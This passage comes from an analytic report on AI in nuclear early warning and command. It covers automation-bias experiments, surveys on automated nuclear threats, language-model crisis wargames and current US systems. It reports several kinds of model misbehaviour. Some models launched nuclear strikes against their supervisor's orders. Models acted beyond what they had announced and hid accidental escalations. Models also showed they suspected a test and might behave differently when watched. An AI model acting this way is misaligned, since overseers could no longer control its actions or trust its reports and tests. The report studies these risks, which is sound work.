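A duty officer with two minutes to report should therefore treat a model's explanation as one more output to check. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant who used to test each warning against the sensor's raw data but can no longer see that data after the system is modernised. Access to the original readings would help that sergeant more than a well-written explanation of them.

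### What remains of the argument from novelty

Scharre's central claim in January 2025 was that AI is "effectively blind and unable to adapt" when a situation falls outside its training data. This is no longer true of AI in general. By late 2026 the best language models were solving research problems that no person had solved, so they could not have been copying the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy, but it also finds that several properties that let people monitor them are weakening.

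Petrov asked why the United States would attack with only five missiles, and Scharre doubted that an AI would have produced that question. A current model given the same facts probably would. That would prove little, since Petrov's story must appear many times in its training text, but it would be rash to base the case against AI on models being unable to do this. Scharre's criticism fits small classifiers better. A program that can output only "missile", "satellite", "debris" or "decoy" will assign a new kind of object to one of those four categories unless its designers have given it a way to report an object as unrecognised.

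Scharre also asked what data anyone would use to train an AI for nuclear war. No such data exists, and better models have not changed that, so there is nothing to validate a model against either. AI's success in mathematics does not make up for this lack, because mathematicians and computers can check a proof line by line. Lin notes that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some ground truth to compare it with. For a judgement that an attack has begun, they would not have that ground truth until the warheads arrived.

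Tests may even become less informative as models become more capable, because the models can suspect that they are being tested. Exame reports that in a November 2026 study by OpenAI, six models wrote down this suspicion in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 5 to 24 per cent of the real coding sessions examined. If a model behaved differently when it suspected a drill, exercises would be a poor guide to how it would behave in a crisis.

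The best reply to Scharre is that human officers haven't been tested against a real attack either. They also train on simulations, so the lack of attack data doesn't by itself show that people are safer than machines. But people at different posts have different training, information and temperaments, so their errors are at least partly independent. If every command post ran the same model on the same data, they could all get the same wrong answer. Comparing screens between posts, which helped expose the false alarm of June 1980, would then seem to confirm the error.

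## What experiments with people show

Putting an officer between a warning program and the President helps only if the officer can tell good advice from bad. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's wrong answer, as the Patriot crews may have done in 2003. Algorithm aversion leads them to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. For this, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

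In nuclear warning, an officer who trusts a program too much may pass on a false alarm. An officer who trusts it too little may dismiss a real attack, or insist that missiles are coming when the program has correctly identified the signal as sunlight reflected off a cloud.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Michael Horowitz, who had objected to the dead hand proposal in 2019, later ran the largest of these experiments with Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military technology. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds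 to answer.

In most rounds an adviser then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The survey randomly presented the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right, whatever the label.

People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How readily they switched on an AI's advice depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. Using a statistical model, they estimate that people with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent and those with the most 16 per cent. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

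The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Switching is not a mistake if the advice is right. Few people were at the expert end, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's judgement improves with experience. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) could easily imagine AI destabilising nuclear command early on, before its users learned how far to trust it. The curve fits that guess, but testing it would require a study of the same users over several years.

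People who had done badly during practice provide better evidence for the value of experience. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the switches between a right and a wrong answer were improvements, roughly what blind switching would produce. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent were improvements.

Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, against an expected 2.5 from tossing a coin. Many were probably guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A trained radar officer would have less reason to take it. People with perfect practice scores changed their answer on an AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who got every practice round wrong.

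### The cadets did better, but why?

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted for differences between the groups) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
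| Switched for an adviser "still undergoing testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched for an adviser with "extensive testing" | 11.7% | 8.5% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, but they do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. That is plausible, but people were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which differed in other ways. The cadets were all at West Point, an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also more often men, more often studied science or engineering, and were much better at recognising the aircraft. The adjustment covers some of these differences, including practice scores,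 but not nationality. The public also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became part of everyday life. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to train a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets and then test all of them.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that under-trust was far more common than over-trust. This figure probably overstates people's aversion to AI advice. They counted 1,592 trials for the public, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the public received any AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 per cent = 1,580). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched a person's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they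 distrust the machine.

### When the advice is to kill

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) offers stronger evidence that people trust AI too little. In the study, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. Its two experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reposted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*.

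The result suggests that soldiers don't simply approve whatever a screen recommends. Experiments described by the Australian Army Research Centre support the same conclusion. Researchers there observed people in realistic simulations involving lethal force, instead of relying on surveys alone, and found that people may not always take an AI tool's data into account.

A nuclear decision would involve far more deaths than any of these scenarios, which might make people even more sceptical. But a warning officer, unlike someone approving a strike, would be judging a program's report that missiles were coming, and rejecting that report could feel as dangerous as accepting it. The Israeli study is stronger evidence that a President would resist an AI's recommendation to launch than that a duty officer would question an AI's report of an attack.

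### What helps people judge advice

People switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested. In the original survey, saying that an AI had undergone extensive testing raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the label in the experiment gave no information about accuracy, because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often. Officers could likewise trust a warning program because it was certified, even though no feasible test could show that its error rate was low enough.

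In the Israeli study, explanations reduced aversion and encouraged people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. This is promising if the explanations are true, but a language model's may not be. A misleading explanation would do harm if it made officers more willing to accept a recommendation.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked what makes officers trust AI. In October 2023, senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated imaginary AI systems that varied in nine ways, including purpose, precision and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also preferred some human control, international regulation and non-lethal uses such as intelligence collection, which scored 0.68.

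These ratings show what officers say they would trust, which may differ from what they would do with four minutes to decide. The scenario was about an army using new technology in a large war, not about advising a President. It also included the numbers of civilian casualties and of soldiers the system had saved, which nobody would know when deciding whether to use it.

Neither aircraft experiment displayed a probability beside the advice, so they can't show whether an officer would handle "60 per cent likely" better than a plain "attack". They also gave people one adviser at a time, so they didn't test the value of a second opinion. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with AI advice, measured both their accuracy and the pressure they felt to conform. That pressure would be a particular concern in a command post if several programs gave the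 same advice only because they shared a fault.

### From a survey to a warning centre

An officer who checks a program's alarms works somewhat like a second sensor, so the earlier single-sensor example can show why both kinds of error matter. Over ten million days, that sensor detected 99 attacks and raised 1,000 false alarms. Suppose officers accept 90 per cent of the real alarms and 18 per cent of the false ones, the rate at which the public followed bad advice. They would accept about 89 real alarms and 180 false ones, so an alarm they accept has a 33 per cent chance of being real. If they accept only 8 per cent of the false alarms, as the cadets might, the chance rises to 53 per cent. In both cases they dismiss about ten real attacks.

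The calculation assumes that officers have evidence of their own to check. In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by looking at the aircraft. When less of the aircraft was visible, they changed their answer to follow an AI about 3.5 percentage points more often. An officer who saw only a program's final assessment would have even less evidence to judge it by.

Nobody in these studies faced a real attack warning or real consequences. In the aircraft task, people also worked alone, whereas duty officers have checklists and superiors, and can telephone colleagues at other command posts. A team might catch an error that one person would miss, but its members might also keep their doubts to themselves if a senior officer believes what the screen shows.

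The number of decisions matters too, because someone who judges ten aircraft carefully might be less careful with the thousandth. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses how decision-support systems expand the scale and speed of attacks, as well as how people respond to each recommendation.

Long experience with a reliable system could even increase automation bias. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An early-warning program that had worked well for years would create those conditions, which a 12-minute survey could not reproduce.

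### A threat that nobody can call off

Automation could also change how people respond to an enemy's threat. A government that threatens to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is threatening something close to suicide, so its opponent may think it is bluffing. Strategists compare this to chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve or crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might similarly force an opponent to back down.

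Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea on the British public and members of parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend. President Putin announces that Russia will fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, a human would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected the NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence have confirmed that this system is on.

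Each member of the public read one version of this threat. The MPs read both, in random order, because there were too few of them to split into groups. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
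| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the 2023 survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the human-controlled one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported using missiles or aircraft, depending on the version. The 2024 survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. With this softer wording, the effect on credibility remained, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

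The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, yet automation reduced the share willing to defy the threat by nine percentage points. That is only ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The study did not test either explanation.

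Together, the three surveys give moderate evidence that automation can strengthen a nuclear threat, and weaker evidence about how it does so. They also bear on whether a rival's automatic system would make leaders more cautious or more alarmed. Some respondents became more cautious about defying the threat, but the surveys included no questions about whether they would put nuclear forces on alert or strike first.

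### The price, and the temptation

Making such a threat also has drawbacks for the country making it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also compared both nuclear threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Among the public, the explicit threats made Russia seem more dangerous, raised support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. They also worked better than the vague warning, with support for defying Russia at 45 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat and 54 per cent after the vague warning.

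However, the automated threat did not change views on spending, disarmament or the danger from Russia significantly more than the threat that Putin controlled. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that people already saw Russia as very threatening, so their opinions may have had little room to change. A leader who had decided to make an explicit nuclear threat might still conclude that automating it would add few political drawbacks. Any new British weapons would also take years to arrive, while the threat might work within days.

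The exception was the fear of accidents. Specialists seem to share the public's worry, at least in general terms. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2021 study by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, which found that a large majority of 85 experts from around the world believed emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. That survey is old for such a fast-moving field and did not cover particular uses of AI in nuclear command. The MPs, by contrast, put the chance of an accidental launch at 26 per cent for the human-controlled threat and 28 per cent for the automated one, too small a difference to be statistically meaningful.

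Fear of an accident gives the government making the threat a reason not to build the system, but it also puts pressure on the other side to give in. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz stress that the Soviet Perimeter system was defensive, whereas the system in their scenario would protect a conquest. It would also lack Perimeter's safeguard of waiting for a nuclear explosion, so a false alarm could set it off.

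Schwartz and Horowitz argue that governments should prepare for the possibility that an adversary will be tempted by automation, but they do not recommend it. Anyone who uses their findings to justify an American dead hand has to account for the fact that, in the scenario, British and American intelligence confirmed the machine existed, leaving no doubt about it. A real government would have to prove that it had given up control, and its opponent would have good reason to suspect a hidden off switch. If the government did prove it, the opponent might respond by automating its own forces, and then neither government could back down.

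## What simulated crises with language models show

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. They describe a crisis to a model, tell it which country it leads and ask for its next move. Usually the model picks from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, though in some games it can write its own orders. A program or a second model then works out the consequences, reports them to the players and prompts them for another move. Each action is scored by how much it escalates the crisis, so researchers can compare models or test how changing one detail of the scenario affects escalation.

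### The early studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations that could sign trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. The most escalatory and erratic model was the only one not trained on human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to steer a model towards the answers they prefer. Stanford HAI takes this as a sign that safety training matters, though one model is weak evidence.

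*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China, which had two moves, 21 possible actions and no nuclear options. The models and experts agreed on about half the actions, and how they differed on the rest depended on the model. A model's aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or simply state a team's decision. In the written discussions, the imaginary players hardly responded to one another, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or preferences.

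These models are now several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, which had similar results. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

### Twenty-one games

The study that made headlines was *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. He set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The models led two fictional countries that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Alpha's leader had a cautious personality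 and was anxious about looking weak, while Beta's was dramatic and unpredictable.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent's word, and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's announcements and actions only afterwards.

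The choices formed a ladder of 30 rungs, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to the nuclear bombardment of cities. Payne's program gave each rung a number but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Concessions were below zero, a limited nuclear strike was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side on the higher rung gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

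Payne also added accidents. An action at the nuclear end of the ladder had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of landing one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen. Only the player responsible knew it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 (threatening cities) or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
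| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 1, by choice | 2, both by accident |
| Wins without a deadline, against other models | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline, against other models | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Actions that matched its announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of the 21. This figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because two of the rungs above 450 are threats against cities, and Payne reports three occasions when a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. In 95 per cent of games, both sides also *signalled* that they might use nuclear weapons, the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

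The 95 per cent figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, but people have misread it as a share of decisions. AI Frontiers, for example, wrote that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". An average game contained about 31 decisions, so a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use at each one would lead to nuclear use in about 95 per cent of games. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, puts the highest rate of nuclear use for any of the three models at 11 per cent of its actions.

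Eight of the 30 rungs were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest choice any model made was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of decisions. Nuclear strikes also rarely made an opponent back down. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) says they did so 25 per cent of the time, a figure repeated in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But in the full paper, the 25 per cent covers all nuclear moves, including signals. For actions at 450 or above on the ladder, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another.

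### Bluffing and being believed

Payne wanted to know why the models acted as they did, and the models wrote more than 750,000 words of reasoning. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, from 200 to 500, its actions went beyond what it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. In its notes, it described this as a plan to take advantage of an opponent who expected restraint.

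In its notes, Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, much like President Nixon's "madman" strategy of seeming irrational enough to be dangerous. Some of this came from the briefing, which described Beta's leader as unpredictable. Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive style whichever country it led.

GPT-5.2 made many threats and seldom carried them out, so its opponents learned to discount them. In one game against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns, then chose a series of nuclear strikes on the 19th, one turn before the deadline. Gemini had noted the gap between GPT-5.2's threats and its actions, and predicted an all-out conventional attack. In another game, Gemini considered in its notes that the empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted nothing worse than a nuclear threat. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation,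 though he leaves open whether this was intentional. A simpler reading is that the model was cautious until it was about to lose, and hadn't planned the surprise.

The notes are useful evidence, but like all written reasoning from language models, they may not show what decided a move. Payne had each model write its assessment and prediction before it chose, and he fed both into the decision. The text could so influence the choice, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

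Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to tell the other side when an escalation was unintended, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. This result is more closely linked to real command systems, because a government that had launched something by mistake would urgently need to say so, and a model drafting its messages might not suggest it.

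### How much the rules decided

In Payne's game, a player that stayed below its opponent on the ladder lost territory, so restraint against an aggressive opponent was a losing strategy by design. The rules also rewarded crossing the nuclear threshold, because a threat against cities could win more territory once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Before then, it counted only as a lesser nuclear threat. Payne takes GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended games as evidence that military power is useless without the willingness to use it. That may be true of real states, but GPT-5.2's restraint would have lost it territory under these rules either way.

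The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, backing down would cost the country its allies. In another, defeat would mean a coup and perhaps the leader's execution. A third described an enemy preparing to attack and included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action." Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, in that third scenario, where the briefing more or less recommended it.

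These scenarios also make the effect of deadlines hard to judge. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines, but the deadline games used different stories, including the coup and the imminent attack. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. To do so, he would need to run the same story with and without a deadline.

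In the simulations, accidents could only escalate a crisis. The LessWrong post criticizes Payne for including them in the models' totals and for citing GPT-5.2 as "willing" to reach all-out war, when accidents had caused both of its all-out wars. The criticism is fair, but Payne disclosed the accidents, and a great deal of nuclear use remains even without those two wars.

All three models played under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain the differences between them. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities and ended after 16 turns.

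In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, put language models in a simulated border crisis. The models, which set their own aims and wrote their own moves, carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

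League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so their results are promising but tentative evidence that the instruction to win matters. They don't show that the instruction explains Payne's results, because his models also chose from a menu. Another explanation, which League and Dawson attribute to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that the training text contains much about coercion and deterrence and little about backing down. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one unchanged model, varying the goals and the menu separately.

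### Is it only a game to them?

A model that reads about "Premier Beta" and a territory score may treat the crisis as fiction, in which a nuclear strike harms nobody. People also treat wargames this way. On ChinaTalk, host Jordan Schneider asked Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, whether human players always want to use nuclear weapons on the last day of a game. Vaddi said that some players "just like to pretend to use nukes", but that it depends on the game's purpose, since a game about restoring peace after a nuclear strike requires somebody to launch one.

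For that reason, Payne's results cannot support the *New York Post*'s headline claim that the models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. No people played his game, and the comparison with history is weak because no leader since 1945 has faced a crisis with a territory score and a fixed final turn. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but he points out that the taboo on nuclear use might break under pressures that no real crisis has produced.

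Reassuring results may be misleading too, because models can behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. A supplier that dismisses alarming simulations as fiction therefore cannot consistently offer a calm one as proof that its product is safe.

### Newer models, asked one question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested language models without an opponent, a score or a deadline. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country in charge and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear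 use.

Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 was in both this study and Payne's, which allows a rough comparison. It made about 20 decisions in each of Payne's games, so even a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use per decision would have led to nuclear use in about a third of the games. It reached 450 or higher in 64 per cent of them. The remaining difference may come from Payne's rules and accidents, or from a long hostile exchange that a single question cannot reproduce.

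The answers were also inconsistent. Models gave the same answer in all five attempts at a crisis prompt only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 42 per cent. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness in each answer. Allowing less randomness might make the answers more repeatable but wouldn't improve their quality.

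The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. This might reflect real differences in policy, and some answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference a bias, because nobody knows the right answer. Adding sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, raising the rate of nuclear answers by four to eight percentage points for three of the eight models.

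Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

### Advice without authority

AI Frontiers argues that such studies examine a situation that will not arise, because political leaders would never give a machine the most important decision of their lives or follow its advice against their own judgement. Payne agrees that nobody is about to give a chatbot the launch codes. These are good reasons not to read his results as a forecast of machines starting a war.

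The results of simulated crises matter even if a leader makes the final decision, because a model can influence that decision before the leader has formed a judgement. Suppose a staff officer asks a model to summarise an adversary's troop movements and draft five possible responses. The President may never learn that the model called an ambiguous exercise a preparation for war, or that it left out a private message to the other side. Automation bias might make the officer less likely to notice either. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* reports that the nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao is concerned that governments short of time could have more reason to rely on automated systems.

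Nobody has shown that these tendencies carry over to real military use. A model that leads a fictional country has a different task from one that drafts a briefing for officers to correct. The multiple-choice answers come closer to advice, but Jensen and colleagues did not test whether they changed a person's decision. They want researchers to test complete products, with the instructions, documents and software that staff would use.

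A defence ministry would have a hard time choosing a safe model by its general reputation or its developer's country. In the crisis questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely of the eight models to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent, and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use. It was the most consistent too, so consistency did not guarantee restraint. GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek made the most nuclear threats and ERNIE 4.5 made the fewest, though all three are Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful in a crisis, yet it declined arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. The ministry would have to test the exact version it planned to buy, on the tasks it had in mind, and again after each update.

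### A sparring partner for planners

Supporters see a more modest use for these models in peacetime exercises. Vaddi recalled that preparing at the White House for possible crises took a lot of staff work. He thought AI might provide a reasonable starting point, as long as people then took over. League and Dawson describe a proposal by Panda and Reddie in which models would write scenarios, work out the results of moves and collect data while people make the strategic decisions. A model could also turn a player's general intention into moves that the rules allow.

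League and Dawson want models to play too. A group of human experts might play a few dozen games over several months, whereas models can play hundreds in hours and record their reasoning for each move. Planners could change one assumption at a time, such as whether a hotline works, and see what else changes.

A planner testing a response to a border crisis could play against several models and look for moves the plan had not allowed for. The models wouldn't have to predict what a real leader would do. GPT-5.2's sudden strike after 18 quiet turns would be a useful surprise in such an exercise. The failure to disclose accidents would also be useful, because it might prompt staff to draft a message in advance telling an adversary that a launch was a mistake.

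The number of nuclear strikes in such games does not show how likely one is in real life. Running the same model a thousand times measures its tendencies more precisely but does not correct them. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation in the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background, so asking one to play a particular foreign leader may produce little more than a stereotype.

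League and Dawson suggest checking models against historical crises, human players and games with known mathematical solutions. These checks could show planners which kinds of questions a model handles badly, but they would not show how leaders behave once nuclear weapons have exploded.

The LessWrong post goes further and proposes giving AI systems a role in real crises, as a sanity check or a veto that could only stop an escalation. A veto would make an unwanted launch less likely, but it could also block a genuine order, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement. An enemy might try to trigger the veto before attacking. A system that could only raise objections would avoid this problem, but officers would still need a way to judge which objections deserved attention.

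## What is already in use and what is being built

Researchers ran the language models in those simulations, and no public evidence shows that any country uses one in its nuclear command. The software governments have installed there is mostly older and more limited. Establishing what exists takes care, because much of it is secret and public discussion mixes equipment in daily use with officers' hopes and companies' plans. The table sorts the best-known American examples by strength of evidence.

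| Status | Example | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Semi-automated missile warning | Computers detect and track possible launches, and people judge the threat |
| In use outside nuclear command | Maven, an intelligence and targeting system | US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran |
| Under development | Machine learning to reduce false missile tracks | A contractor was building it for the Space Force in 2024 |
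| Under development | AI to defend nuclear networks against hackers | Strategic Command described its plans in 2025, and work continued in 2026 |
| Announced | A program to combine sensor and intelligence data | The Pentagon asked companies for proposals in September 2026 |
| Suggested | AI to choose the route for a launch order | An Air Force general described the idea in 2025 |
| Alleged | AI to predict nuclear launches and help prevent them by force | A magazine inferred it from contracts and officers' statements |

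### Missile warning, old and new

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with operators still interpreting what the software detects. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop called this software "classic AI", meaning that it follows rules programmers wrote by hand. Its uses include combining data from several command centres. The participants thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning too, but did not know whether it was considering software that generates text or images.

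They also counted early warning, along with maintenance, among the low-stakes uses. That may be fair for programs built on rules that engineers have read and corrected for decades. It would be a mistake to give a newly trained classifier the same rating just because it does the same job, since a false report of an attack is equally dangerous whichever program produces it.

Much of the surrounding equipment is outdated. Breaking Defense notes that nuclear command systems used floppy disks until 2019, and that staff in operations centres may still type in information or read it out over secure telephones. Workshop participants with government experience said old equipment limits how soon anyone could add modern AI.

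The clearest public example of machine learning for missile warning is software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object was a missile. In November 2026, Agahi still described the benefits as depending on the software succeeding.

Using several features together makes sense, because a rocket body falling out of orbit can also be fast and high. But a hypersonic glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, and a program trained on high, regular arcs might reject it. The harm would depend on whether the program deleted the track or left it on the screen with a lower rating.

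### Two seconds from sensor to screen

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) is a request for proposals from a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. It gave companies until 24 September to propose AI software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. New data should appear within five seconds of arriving, preferably within two, and each alert should carry a confidence score. The software should send its results to other machines as well as to people, and its alerts should be usable with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or full automation.

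The request does not mention nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as an aid to missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. A wrong answer might waste an interceptor in missile defence, but it could do far more damage in a conference with the President. Missile defence and nuclear warning share radars, and the program's alerts can pass from machine to machine, so its role in nuclear command would depend on which systems people later connected it to.

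The Defense Innovation Unit asks for the planned system to use open standards, which would let it replace one company's component with another's without publishing the code. Military Times also incorrectly calls the system open-source.

Some of the requirements would make the program easier to check. The program must show its reasoning and record where its data came from, and the company must document the algorithms and the training and test data. An inspector could use those documents to find out, for instance, whether the developers had trained the program as if attacks happened on half of all days.

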